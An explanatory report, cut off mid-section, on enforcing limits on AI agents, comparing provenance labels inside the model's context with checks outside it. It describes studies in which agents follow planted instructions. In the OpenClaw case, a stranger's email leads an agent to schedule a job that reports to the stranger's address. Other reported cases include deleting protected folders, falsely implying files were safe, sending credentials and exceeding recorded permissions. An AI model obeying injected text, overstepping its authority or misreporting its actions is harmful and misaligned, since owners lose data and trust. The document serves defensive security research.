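# Enforcing limits on an AI agent's actions inside or outside the model loop

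## How an AI agent acts and where a control can sit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Owners connect an agent to their email, files, calendars and payment accounts, where it acts with the owner's powers. It also has to read text that other people wrote, such as incoming mail, web pages and shared documents. Some of that text contains instructions from people who have no authority over the agent, and the model may follow those instructions.

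Designers can try to prevent this in two places. They can add rules, warnings and labels to the text the model reads and rely on the model to comply, or they can add a check to the software around the model that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model outputs. These approaches give very different guarantees because of how an agent runs.

### One turn of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user asks Codex, for example, to add a diagram to a project's README file, Codex first builds a list that contains general instructions for the model, a description of each tool the model may call, a note on which folders it may write to, any preferences the user has saved, and the name of the current folder. The user's request goes at the end. A server arranges the list into one prompt and converts it into tokens, which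 are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model generates more tokens, and the server turns them back into text.

That text is either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model requests a call to the shell, the tool that runs commands, to print the README file. At this point the model has only produced a few lines of structured text that name a tool and its arguments, and nothing has happened on the user's computer. Codex reads those lines, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

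This cycle is the model loop, and the model's context is all the text it reads before its next output. The runtime is the software that builds the context and carries out the calls. Many engineers call it the harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses that word for the layer that controls what reaches the model, how actions run and what the system keeps for later.

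Text accumulates in the context. A web page that the agent fetched in its third step is still there in its fortieth, and it carries over into the user's next request. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may lose the page's exact words but keep their substance. A designer can put a check between the model's proposal of an action and the runtime's execution of it. The place where a system allows or refuses a proposed action is its enforcement point.

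### Instructions and data in one sequence

Ordinary software can easily keep a user's request separate from the contents of an email, but that separation weakens as the text is prepared for the model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, explains that a program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "system", "user" or "assistant". A template then flattens the list into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each message begins, and the model continues that sequence. Codex ranks the roles, with system messages at the top, but the model has to apply the ranking because the flattening does not enforce it.

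An owner's request and a stranger's email reach the model in the same form. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, points out that a claim of authority inside untrusted content is just more tokens chosen by the attacker. Anyone can type "system override" into an email. But the attacker does not control the role that the runtime assigns to a message, the system prompt, or any check outside the model. The problem arises when the model has to judge from the content alone whether a claim of authority is genuine.

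In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in content that an agent will read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that a third party could attack remotely by planting text where an application would retrieve it, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing hostile prompts directly. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools. The planted text could be invisible on a web page or arrive by email, and it could be a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They compared processing untrusted text to running unknown code, and noted that an injection could outlast the session if the agent copied it into memory.

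Attackers have since started using the technique. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google scanned successive versions of a public web archive and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. In the same period, the security company Forcepoint found a page with instructions for a complete PayPal transaction, aimed at any agent able to make payments. Many of the other injections were harmless, including pranks, and neither company saw sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes emails that contain both a lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. The company that analysed the emails did not say how common they were.

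Developers have tried to detect prompt injections, to train models to prioritize real instructions over instruction-like text in the data, and to mark for the model which text is data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objects that all these methods lay a distinction between instruction and data over a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". SQL injection is an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the agency's view that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

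Even with better training, another difficulty would remain, because a useful agent has to let strangers' text influence what it does. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its owner's free times. The email is supposed to trigger the reply, so a rule that outside text may never affect an action would disable this assistant.

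### The confused deputy and the reference monitor

The NCSC recommends treating prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy described the problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, with an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

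Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission attached to the compiler itself. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Banning certain file names would not have solved this, since users sometimes had good reason to write into other directories and the set of sensitive files kept changing. Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

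Much like the compiler, an agent has authority from its owner and receives text from anybody. Its position is arguably worse, because a model receives everything in one sequence. The compiler received the file name in a separate slot, so a programmer could tell which part of the input the user had supplied.

Computer security has had a standard design for the missing check, called a reference monitor, since the early 1970s. It checks every attempt by a running program to use a file, a device or another program against what the program's user is allowed to do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct. These requirements are hard to meet for an agent. The monitor isn't tamper-proof if the agent can edit its own policy file. An agent that has lost its mail tool can also bypass the check if it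 can still send the same message from the command line. The size requirement is a reason not to use a second language model as the monitor, since nobody can verify a large model the way they can verify a short program.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned similar ideas into design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is hard with an agent because the same model produces the calls its owner wanted and the calls a stranger inspired. Their principle of fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless there is a reason to permit it. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user soon complains, but if the default is to permit, a designer who forgets to forbid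 something dangerous lets it through and perhaps nobody notices. An agent's check is fail-closed in this sense if the system refuses an action whenever the check is missing, uncertain or broken.

### A test for inside and outside

An out-of-loop control still holds when the model outputs the exact tool call an attacker would have written. An in-loop control fails in that case because it depends on the model reading something and complying.

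A sentence in the system prompt that forbids deleting files is in-loop, and so is a warning wrapped around an email. A mail server that blocks delivery to outside addresses is out-of-loop. Codex has both kinds. A message in its context describes the sandbox, the restricted environment in which commands run, and the sandbox restricts those commands whether or not the model takes in the message. Bolin adds that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so whether a control is in-loop or out-of-loop can vary by tool within a single agent.

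Dongol builds a similar worst case into a formal definition of security. The attacker chooses which text the model obeys and when, and a trusted monitor allows or denies each call. In one example, an email tells the agent to fetch a web address that contains the owner's account number. The monitor withdraws the web-fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email, so when the model attempts the fetch, the monitor denies it and the number does not leak. However, a task that needed the tool after the agent read the email would now fail. A monitor that denied every call would also meet Dongol's definition, so designers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

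Some controls are harder to place. A second model that screens the first model's tool calls is outside the first model's loop and will catch some bad calls. But if the second model also reads the attacker's text, the attacker may mislead it too. The test then applies to the screening model's own worst output, and the control fails it. A control can also pass the test and still check the wrong thing, as in the following case.

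### The health-check example

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, trace an attack through the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs continuously under its owner's identity. The attacker can only send an email to an inbox that the agent reads, and has no password or access to the machine.

An email from a stranger offers a friendly tip about a daily "health check", a routine test that a system is working, and includes a web address that belongs to the stranger. The agent summarises the email, including the address, in a note in its long-term memory. Days later the owner asks the agent to "set up that daily health-check we got the email about". The agent retrieves the note and proposes a scheduled job that reports to the stranger's address. Once the job is created, the computer's scheduler runs it every day without calling the model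 and without any further contact from the stranger.

OpenClaw has an out-of-loop control here, which allows only the owner to create scheduled jobs. The job passes this check because the runtime treats the call as the owner's, and the owner did ask for a health check. The code that receives the job accepts any ordinary web address as the destination. The owner can see the name of the tool the agent is calling but has no way to connect the address to the person who sent the email. As with Hardy's compiler, the request and the permission are legitimate, but one argument came from the wrong person.

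The email offers a tip and an address, and the owner later gives the instruction in good faith. Because the email need not contain anything that looks like a command, a filter that searches incoming mail for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would not catch it.

The attack requires the owner to have enabled the scheduler and outbound network access, which go beyond the baseline settings that Maloyan and Namiot assume. They leave a full measurement of how often it succeeds to a later study. In a small probe, a model with a security warning in its context still proposed the stranger's job in nearly every trial, while a gate they built outside the loop blocked it. The step from email to memory is realistic. *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers research in which a single email left a lasting false note in a personal agent's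 memory.

Three kinds of control could apply to this job. Provenance labels record which source a piece of data came from or was influenced by. Here, they would show that the request came from the owner and the address from an email. A closed action set is a finite list of permitted kinds of action, and the system refuses everything outside it. This list would determine whether the agent may create scheduled jobs that report to outside addresses at all. An action attestation is an authenticated statement, made before execution, that an authorised party approves one exact action. The owner asked for a health check but never approved a job with that address in it.

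## Provenance labels that the model reads

The easiest way to use a provenance label is to show it to the model and rely on the model to act on it. OpenClaw, the agent in the health-check example, does this. Its runtime wraps text from outside in markers with a unique identifier and adds a security notice. Maloyan and Namiot traced those markers through the source code and found that they go only into the context. No later step checks them before a tool runs, so they are an in-loop control.

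Designers have put readable labels into the text itself, into the model's training and, most recently, into the arithmetic inside the model.

### Markers and warnings in the text

A delimiter is a string that the runtime places before and after untrusted text, and the prompt explains that anything in between is data. If the string is always the same, an attacker can type the closing delimiter halfway through an email, and the rest of the email then appears to be outside the untrusted section. A random identifier in each delimiter prevents this forgery because the attacker cannot guess it, but the model may still obey instructions between the delimiters. In a variant called the sandwich, the runtime repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text so that the attacker's text does not come last.

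Spotlighting marks untrusted text throughout. The runtime might replace every space in an email with a rare character, or encode the whole email in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in that form. In a long document, a planted sentence may be thousands of tokens away from a delimiter, but a mark between every two words is always close to it.

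Model developers recommend similar measures. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for people who build on its models, covers hardened system prompts, input screening and careful handling of tool output.

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compares several of these markings on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Its main benchmark hides an instruction in harmless text and checks the answer for a string that would appear only if the model had obeyed. Without a defence, the model obeyed 32.5% of the planted instructions. The sandwich reduced that to 25.5%, random markers to 15.8% and delimiters to 11.7%. The markings did not reliably help on other material. On a set of maths problems, random markers raised the attackers' success rate from 17.2% to 26.6%.

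### Training the model to respect the source

A model that was not trained on a delimiter must rely on its general reading ability to interpret it. Developers therefore train models on examples in which the right answer depends on the source of an instruction. To create an instruction hierarchy, they rank the roles in a conversation, typically with the system message above the user and the user above tool outputs. They reward the model for following the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

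StruQ and SecAlign apply the idea to the boundary between a prompt and its data. StruQ puts the two in separate, formatted parts of the input and fine-tunes the model on examples where the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign pairs two answers to the same injected input, one that follows the owner's request and one that follows the injection, and trains the model to prefer the first. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SecAlign cut the attack success rate to 2.0% on the main benchmark and to zero on two unfamiliar sets of attacks, though 6.9% of attacks in another small set still worked.

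Zhang and colleagues object that neither method changes how the model computes. The model learns resistance from examples of attacks, but it still applies the same operations to a token from a stranger's email as to one the owner typed.

### Building the source into the model

In the proposed alternative, the application assigns every token a ring number before the model runs. Ring 0 holds the operator's instructions, ring 1 the model's own earlier output, ring 2 the user's input and other trusted content, and ring 3 untrusted content from outside. An attacker who writes every word of an email still can't change its ring number.

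The model represents each token as a vector, and Zhang and colleagues add to it a second, learned vector for the token's ring. They also change attention, the step in which each token draws information from the tokens before it. An ordinary model scores how relevant token j is to token i from their vectors, then uses an exponential function to turn the scores into weights. The modified model adds a term that depends only on the two rings:

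score(i, j) = content score(i, j) + B(ring of i, ring of j)

Most entries of B start at zero, but the entry is a large negative number, −δ, when a token of the user's request or of the model's own output attends to untrusted text. This multiplies the untrusted token's weight by e^(−δ) before the model rescales the weights to sum to one. If δ were 5, for instance, the token would keep less than 1% of its original weight before rescaling.

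Training has two stages. The first uses about 105,000 examples of ordinary tasks, so that the model keeps its abilities once the new parts are in place. The second uses about 60,000 more examples, about 24,000 of which contain an injection that the model must ignore.

On Llama 3 8B, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded on the main benchmark, and at most 0.03% on the three unfamiliar sets. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also got below 1% on the main benchmark but let through as many as 8.6% of the unfamiliar attacks, so the architecture helped most where the training examples did not match the attack. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the model's weights. A standard method of searching for adversarial text succeeded 50.7% of the time against the undefended model and 1.4% of the time against the defended one. When they set B to zero in the finished model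 but left the ring vectors in place, success on the main benchmark rose to 72%, far above the undefended model's rate. Labelling the tokens without constraining attention therefore gave no protection.

These results depend on very precise labels. In the training data and the test set built with it, only the planted instruction is in ring 3, while the harmless text around it is in ring 2. In real use, nothing marks which sentence of an email an attacker planted, so the runtime would have to put the whole email in ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then also suppress legitimate content in ring 3, and suggest separate rings for trusted and untrusted documents.

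The paper reports that a judge found the modified Llama model's answers about as good as the original's. But the test used general requests with no untrusted document to read, so it could not show whether an assistant built this way can still answer a stranger's meeting request. B also reduces the influence of untrusted text but does not rule it out, because a token with a high enough content score can offset −δ.

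### The case for labels in the context

Labels in the context are easy to deploy. A delimiter takes a few lines of code and a few extra tokens, and a developer trains a model to resist injections once for everyone who uses it. Nobody has to rewrite the tools or write a policy for each task.

Provenance labels can also keep the agent more useful than a blunt external rule would. For example, a rule that withdraws a tool once the agent has read untrusted text also blocks the owner's uses of that tool. A model that follows the labels can answer a meeting request and ignore a request for the owner's passwords further down in the same message.

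Doing that requires a judgement about meaning, which is hard to build into software outside the loop. A program can check whether a folder is on a list that the agent may delete, but it can't easily determine whether the owner wanted that folder deleted today. In Leong's test of an external monitor, attackers could still induce deletions that the agent's permit covered. If a model can interpret both the request and the source of each sentence, it has a chance of detecting a permitted deletion that the owner did not want.

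Models have also quickly become better at resisting attacks. According to Digital Applied's (2026) reading of the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. A designer who rejected delimiters after testing them on a model from 2023 would be relying on old evidence.

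### Relative security

These results come from a benchmark of known attacks, so they cannot rule out that other attacks would succeed. Dongol looks for a criterion that could be proved to hold, starting from what it should mean for an agent to be secure.

Classical noninterference requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the owner's private data. An assistant that emails its owner's free times to anyone who requests a meeting violates this by design. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both carry out the same plan under the same external monitor, but the model in the reference agent never obeys untrusted text, so any difference between the two comes from an injection.

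Dongol defines a leak as a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the owner's secrets differ, and the attacker observes something different. The attacker can then tell those two secrets apart. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart by attacking it, the attacker could also have told them apart with some input to the reference agent.

Suppose a stranger emails the meeting assistant the instruction "send your calendar", and the model obeys. The stranger learns when the owner is free, but an honest meeting request would have revealed the same information, so the agent passes. Now suppose the assistant also has access to a password reset code, and the email asks for the code. The reference agent never sends the code, whatever email it receives, so the agent fails if the model obeys.

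The definition is lenient about how much a leak reveals. In a task where a stranger may guess a secret number and the agent answers yes or no, an agent that is injected into sending the number itself still counts as relatively secure. This is because for any two numbers, some guess gets a different answer for each, even though each honest answer reveals far less than the number. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input without regard to the secret. The framework covers only agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. It also covers only leaks, so an injection that makes an agent delete files but reveals nothing to the attacker does not count as a failure.

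### Why marking alone proves nothing

Dongol represents a model's vulnerability to injections as a function, parse. Parse takes untrusted text and returns the tool call that the model would treat the text as requesting, or nothing. The attacker chooses this function and can therefore pick the most vulnerable model that the agent might contain. For the email in the earlier account-number example, parse returns the fetch that leaks the number.

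Suppose that the runtime now applies a function, mark, to all untrusted text before the model reads it. The proof requires only that mark is injective, meaning that two different texts never become the same marked text. Delimiters satisfy this, and so does any form of spotlighting that keeps the whole message readable. An injective function has an inverse, mark⁻¹, which strips the marking off again. The attacker can therefore choose a model with a different weakness:

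parse′(x) = parse(mark⁻¹(x))

When this model receives the marked email, the marking cancels out:

parse′(mark(email)) = parse(mark⁻¹(mark(email))) = parse(email)

The result is the same fetch as before, and the account number leaks. The argument relies only on the marking being injective, so any other injective marking would fail in the same way.

Nobody deploys the worst possible model, and Dongol's framework can also analyse a better one. If the model honours the marking, so that parse returns nothing for every marked text, the agent never makes an injected call. It then behaves exactly as the reference agent does and is relatively secure. Dongol also finds that the same agent leaks in the worst case, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that the model honours the marking. The worst-case proof does not show that real models ignore labels, and a real attacker cannot choose the model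 and has to search for text that works on it.

Training and architectural changes are attempts to make the assumption true. A sanitiser, a program that rewrites untrusted text before the model reads it, is another, but the assumption becomes that the rewritten text never works as an instruction. A designer can make this more likely to hold by passing on only values in a fixed format, such as a date, but that discards everything else in the message.

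### Attacks designed for the defence

How often real models follow provenance labels depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for the particular defence in use. According to Dongol's summary, these attacks bypassed twelve recent defences, including spotlighting, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Maloyan and Namiot cite success rates of 90% or more. Some of the twelve were defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules, so Maloyan and Namiot treat the result as supporting evidence about provenance labels, not as proof. The result does show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

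Maloyan and Namiot's probe of the health-check attack needed no such effort. They gave an unnamed frontier reasoning model OpenClaw's security warning word for word, the memory note containing the stranger's address, enclosed in OpenClaw's markers, and the owner's request to set up the health check from the email. In 19 of 20 trials the model produced a valid scheduled job that reported to the stranger, and in the other it produced an empty result. A two-stage version of the probe produced such a job in 7 of 10 trials.

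The samples are small, and with ten trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The probe also covers only one model and one scenario. It has no matching trials without the warning, so it cannot measure how much the warning helped. It does show that a capable model can receive a correct label and still propose the attacker's job.

Besides inattention, a good reason for this is that markers and warnings are mostly meant to stop the model from treating data as instructions, and here the model may have used the stranger's address only as data. To refuse, it would have had to conclude that an outside source should not determine where a scheduled job sends its reports, even though the owner had pointed to that source.

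Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case where a label would have helped even less. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A label would have correctly marked the prompt as coming from the user, because the employee had pasted it in.

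### Leong's deletion experiments

Leong tested many more models on a task where the attacker does have to give an instruction. The October 2026 version of the study corrects and replaces an earlier one whose headline conclusions Leong no longer supports. In the main experiment, an agent with a file-deletion tool has a memory record that tells it to preserve a project folder. An attacker has planted another record, falsely claiming the authority to order a clean-up. The system prompt tells the agent to consult its memory and does not forbid deletion. Leong wrote 50 versions of the planted record and tried each one ten times on 29 models, which gave 14,294 valid trials. The deletions were simulated.

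The rate of successful attacks depends heavily on what counts as one:

| What counts as success | Average across models | Models above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A delete call that names the protected folder | 1.21% | 4 of 29 |
| A delete call that covers the protected folder, including one on a parent folder | 12.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Any delete call | 20.2% | 16 of 29 |

Leong fixed the narrowest rule before collecting the data. None of the 50 records named a folder, so the models had to pick one, and they usually picked the parent of the protected folder. Under that rule, this is a failed attack, although on a real computer deleting the parent folder and its contents would destroy the protected folder too. Leong therefore added the middle rule, under which the rate was 12.9% with the planted record and 0.08% without it. The 12.9% is the relevant figure for an owner who wants to know whether the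 files would survive, but Leong chose the rule after seeing the data, and no real files were at stake.

Leong also had two other models judge what the agents wrote in the trials where an agent deleted a parent folder. In 62% of these trials, both judges found that the agent reported a deletion and stated or implied that the protected folder was safe. An owner who relied on the agent's report could easily miss the loss.

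The averages hide large differences between models. Eight of the 29 never made a call that covered the protected folder, while GPT-4.1-mini made one for 46 of the 50 records. The system prompt also mattered. When Leong tested 15 models with new attacks and a prompt that explicitly forbade deletion, they obeyed the attacks in 1.76% of trials, and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132 successful attacks. Because the attacks also changed, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the prompt.

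A separate test examined whether an unverified claim in memory could override a restriction in the system prompt, which is at the top of the role hierarchy. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access, the user asked for a deletion, and only the memory record varied. When the record claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the deletion in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 of 50 and GPT-5.5 in none. A record of the same length that only gave a practical reason for the deletion had no effect on any of the models.

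### Wording, dates and what the model represents

When Leong gave GPT-5.5 a planted record with many official-sounding markers such as "OVERRIDE", it never deleted anything. In the same session, a calm request to clear temporary files, with no claim of authority, succeeded in 84% of trials. A version suggesting that everyone had already agreed to the clean-up succeeded every time. The model was apparently detecting text that looks like an attack, which is different from checking who wrote it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four such rewordings but deleted the files in 69.3% of trials when the instruction was the third item in a dull list of tasks.

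The defender's wording matters as much as the attacker's. Leong tested ten models with two versions of an instruction to examine the planted record before acting. With the shorter version, GPT-4.1-mini described the claim of authority as untrustworthy in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in only 6. The longer version asked whether claims appeared authentic or fabricated, and ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request. With that version, GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in all 150 trials without voicing doubt. Seven of the ten models made no deletions under either version, including GPT-5.4, which had deleted the files every time without the instruction. A warning can therefore work on one model and fail on another. Models called the record suspect in only 25 of the 509 deletions that followed such an instruction.

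A developer also can't test a model once and rely on the result. GPT-5.2 deleted the files in none of the trials in July 2026, 24.2% on 14 August and 9.3% two days later, while GPT-5.4 went from 100% in July to zero in August. Leong warns that the scripts or the wording differed between some of these dates, so changes in the model may not be the cause. A more controlled comparison kept the prompts the same and grouped the trials by an identifier for the server configuration that answered. GPT-4.1 deleted the files in 16 of 74 trials under one configuration and 1 of 126 under another. A developer who calls a model by name may not know which configuration will respond.

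Leong also tested whether the internal activity of four open models reflects the source of a text. A simple classifier trained on that activity could tell system, user, memory and retrieved text apart with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The classifier seems to have relied on formatting rather than an internal sense of provenance, because it was nearly perfect from the first layer, before much processing, and fell to chance when Leong removed the formatting. A stricter test suggested that it could also be picking up the wording of phrases that announce a source. Pushing the models' activity along the direction associated with source did not change whether their output mentioned the deletion tool in any of 1,895 trials, although that measure is too crude to rule out an effect on actions. The label clearly reaches the models, but the experiments leave open whether it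 affects which actions they take.

The study's best result for in-loop controls came from a test with an automated adaptive attacker, a language model that repeatedly rewrote the attack and kept the versions that worked best. Against the strongest single prompt defence for GPT-4.1-mini, it took at most 50 queries to find a version that always succeeded. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it made 900 queries over 20 rounds and never succeeded. The attacker in that test was GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly weak model, so a stronger one might do better, but Claude Sonnet 5's resistance is still a real obstacle for anyone without a better method.

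### One attempt and a hundred

Developers also report strong resistance with occasional failures. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 adaptive attempts.

A simple calculation shows how a small rate can grow in this way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

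1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence fails against each attempt with probability p = 0.001, an attacker who makes n = 100 independent attempts has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic's measured figure is lower than that. Rounding could explain the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8% after 100 attempts. But the formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is a poor assumption. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a hard one keep failing for the same reason, which makes the combined rate lower than the formula's result. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which raises the combined rate.

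The formula can be far off, as figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, gives results for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% after 24 tries, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Evidently, all 200 attempts failed in some scenarios. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards. A resistance figure for a model therefore means little without the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use.

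Safeguards around the model can also make a large difference. Anthropic tested agents that use a web browser against an adaptive attacker, which had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with Anthropic's improved safeguards. Both rates were lower than those of its predecessors.

Anthropic concludes that protection in the model layer will never be fully effective and cannot stand alone, because training and prompts affect what an agent tends to do, not what it is able to do. An attacker can also try many targets instead of persisting against one. Someone who sends a single email to each of 10,000 agents, with a 0.1% chance of success per agent, can expect about ten successes, even if the attempts are not independent. The attacker does not need to know in advance which owners will be affected.

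## Provenance labels that the model writes

A provenance label can be wrong when it is first written. Agents rewrite their own notes, summarize long conversations and sometimes draft the rules that will limit them. In each case, a model decides what to record about who said or allowed what. It therefore matters whether the model can write labels, as well as whether it reads them.

| | The model can write the label | The model cannot write the label |
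|---|---|---|
| **The acting model reads it** | A note in the agent's memory that the owner has approved a purchase | OpenClaw's markers around an incoming email |
| **The acting model does not read it** | A list of permitted payments that a model drafts and separate software enforces | The source tags in Maloyan and Namiot's gate, which the runtime sets when a message arrives |

OpenClaw's markers fail if the model ignores them. The drafted list of payments also depends on the model, though less obviously, because an earlier model output determined what is on it. The list looks like an out-of-loop control because software enforces it whatever the model outputs later, but an attacker who influenced the earlier output has already got past the check.

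A label that the model can write reflects the model's judgment about its sources. The runtime can record that an email came through the mail connection because it fetched the email. The model has to infer who was responsible for a claim from only the text in its context. If it misreads that text, the label is wrong. If a stranger wrote part of the text to mislead the model, the label may be wrong in the way the stranger intended.

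*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) describes the same weakness in A2A, a protocol that lets one agent give a task to another. The connection can authenticate the sender, but a claim about provenance in the message is ordinary text with no cryptographic link to the facts. In Han's experiments, a strong warning label reduced the share of malicious tasks that models failed to refuse by 56 to 61 percentage points. Attackers could weaken that benefit by adding one line that made the message appear to come from the local user. Memory mattered more than any label, and models refused less often when their memory recorded an earlier success and more often when it recorded a failure.

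### Permissions in memory

An agent can't keep all its past conversations in its context, so a model usually condenses them into short notes. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this step often removes the source of the information. A user's own statement and a third party's report can both become the note "The user lives in Seattle", although only the user's statement should allow the agent to update the user's profile.

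The study used 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other from a source that could not authorise the action in question. The study tested seven models with seven ways of writing memory, for 49 combinations. In 48 of them, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had. In the other, the model kept none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models kept 26.0% of the unauthorised claims. They recorded 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, or about two thirds of those they kept, with too much authority.

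In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) studied permissions that change over time. Their benchmark has no attacker. One model, the writer, turns an organisation's messages into a memory of who may do what. Another model, the executor, sees only that memory and a new request. A hidden ledger records what the approvers actually allowed.

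In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a vendor for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing system lists the vendor under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer copies that category into the permission, and a $6,000 order for refreshments now appears authorised.

When writers updated structured records one batch of messages at a time, the memory wrongly showed permission for 10.5% of unauthorised requests in cybersecurity, 25.9% in procurement and 45.4% in finance. Executors acted on these false permissions in 99.0% of trials. When a correct memory replaced the faulty one, executors took the unauthorised action in only 1 of 390 trials, so the fault lay in the record, not the executor. When writers saw the whole history at once, executors using their structured records took at most 1.5% of unauthorised actions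 in any of the three fields.

The agent's own activity can also create false permissions. In a further experiment, Cerruti and colleagues added a log line after each request stating what the executor had done, and had the writer update the memory before the next request. A control received empty notices equally often. After three rounds, the writers had created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's log lines, while the control had 4 that cited only the empty notices. In one run, the executor correctly escalated an unauthorised $5,700 coffee order instead of placing it. The writer then turned the logged escalation and order details into an active permission for exactly that buyer, vendor, category and amount.

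The false records did little direct harm given how many there were. Unauthorised actions were 2.7 percentage points more frequent than in the control, and legitimate actions were 14.3 points less frequent. The cybersecurity memories had lost genuine permissions, and the researchers did not trace which log lines caused the loss.

They then added an instruction to record only permissions that an authorised approver had actually granted. This reduced the number of records based on the agent's own log by 91% but did not restore the lost legitimate actions. In the main experiment, which had no such log, the instruction cut the rate of unauthorised actions by about two thirds in procurement, to 8.5%, and by about three quarters in finance, to 11.8%. In cybersecurity, the rate nearly doubled, from 10.5% to 20.4%.

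The cybersecurity failures had a different cause. A duty officer replaced the whole list of permissions in one signed message, and the writers often failed to save the new list because it was too long or badly formatted, so the old permissions stayed active. A rule about whose statements to accept doesn't help a writer that understands the change correctly but fails to save it. The instruction made these failures about two thirds more common, and nobody has explained why.

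### Summaries of a long context

Compaction, the shortening of an overlong context, carries similar risks when a model writes the summary, which may omit a restriction. Cerruti and colleagues mention an email agent that lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when its context was compacted in February 2026. It deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

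Compaction can also create a permission. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) examined how compaction affects Progent, a system that derives an agent's permissions from its owner's request. A model turns the request into a policy that lists the tools the agent may call and limits their arguments. Ordinary software checks each call against the policy. Progent takes the request from the latest user message. Claude Code, and Codex when it compacts locally, put the compaction summary in that position, as they did in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded.

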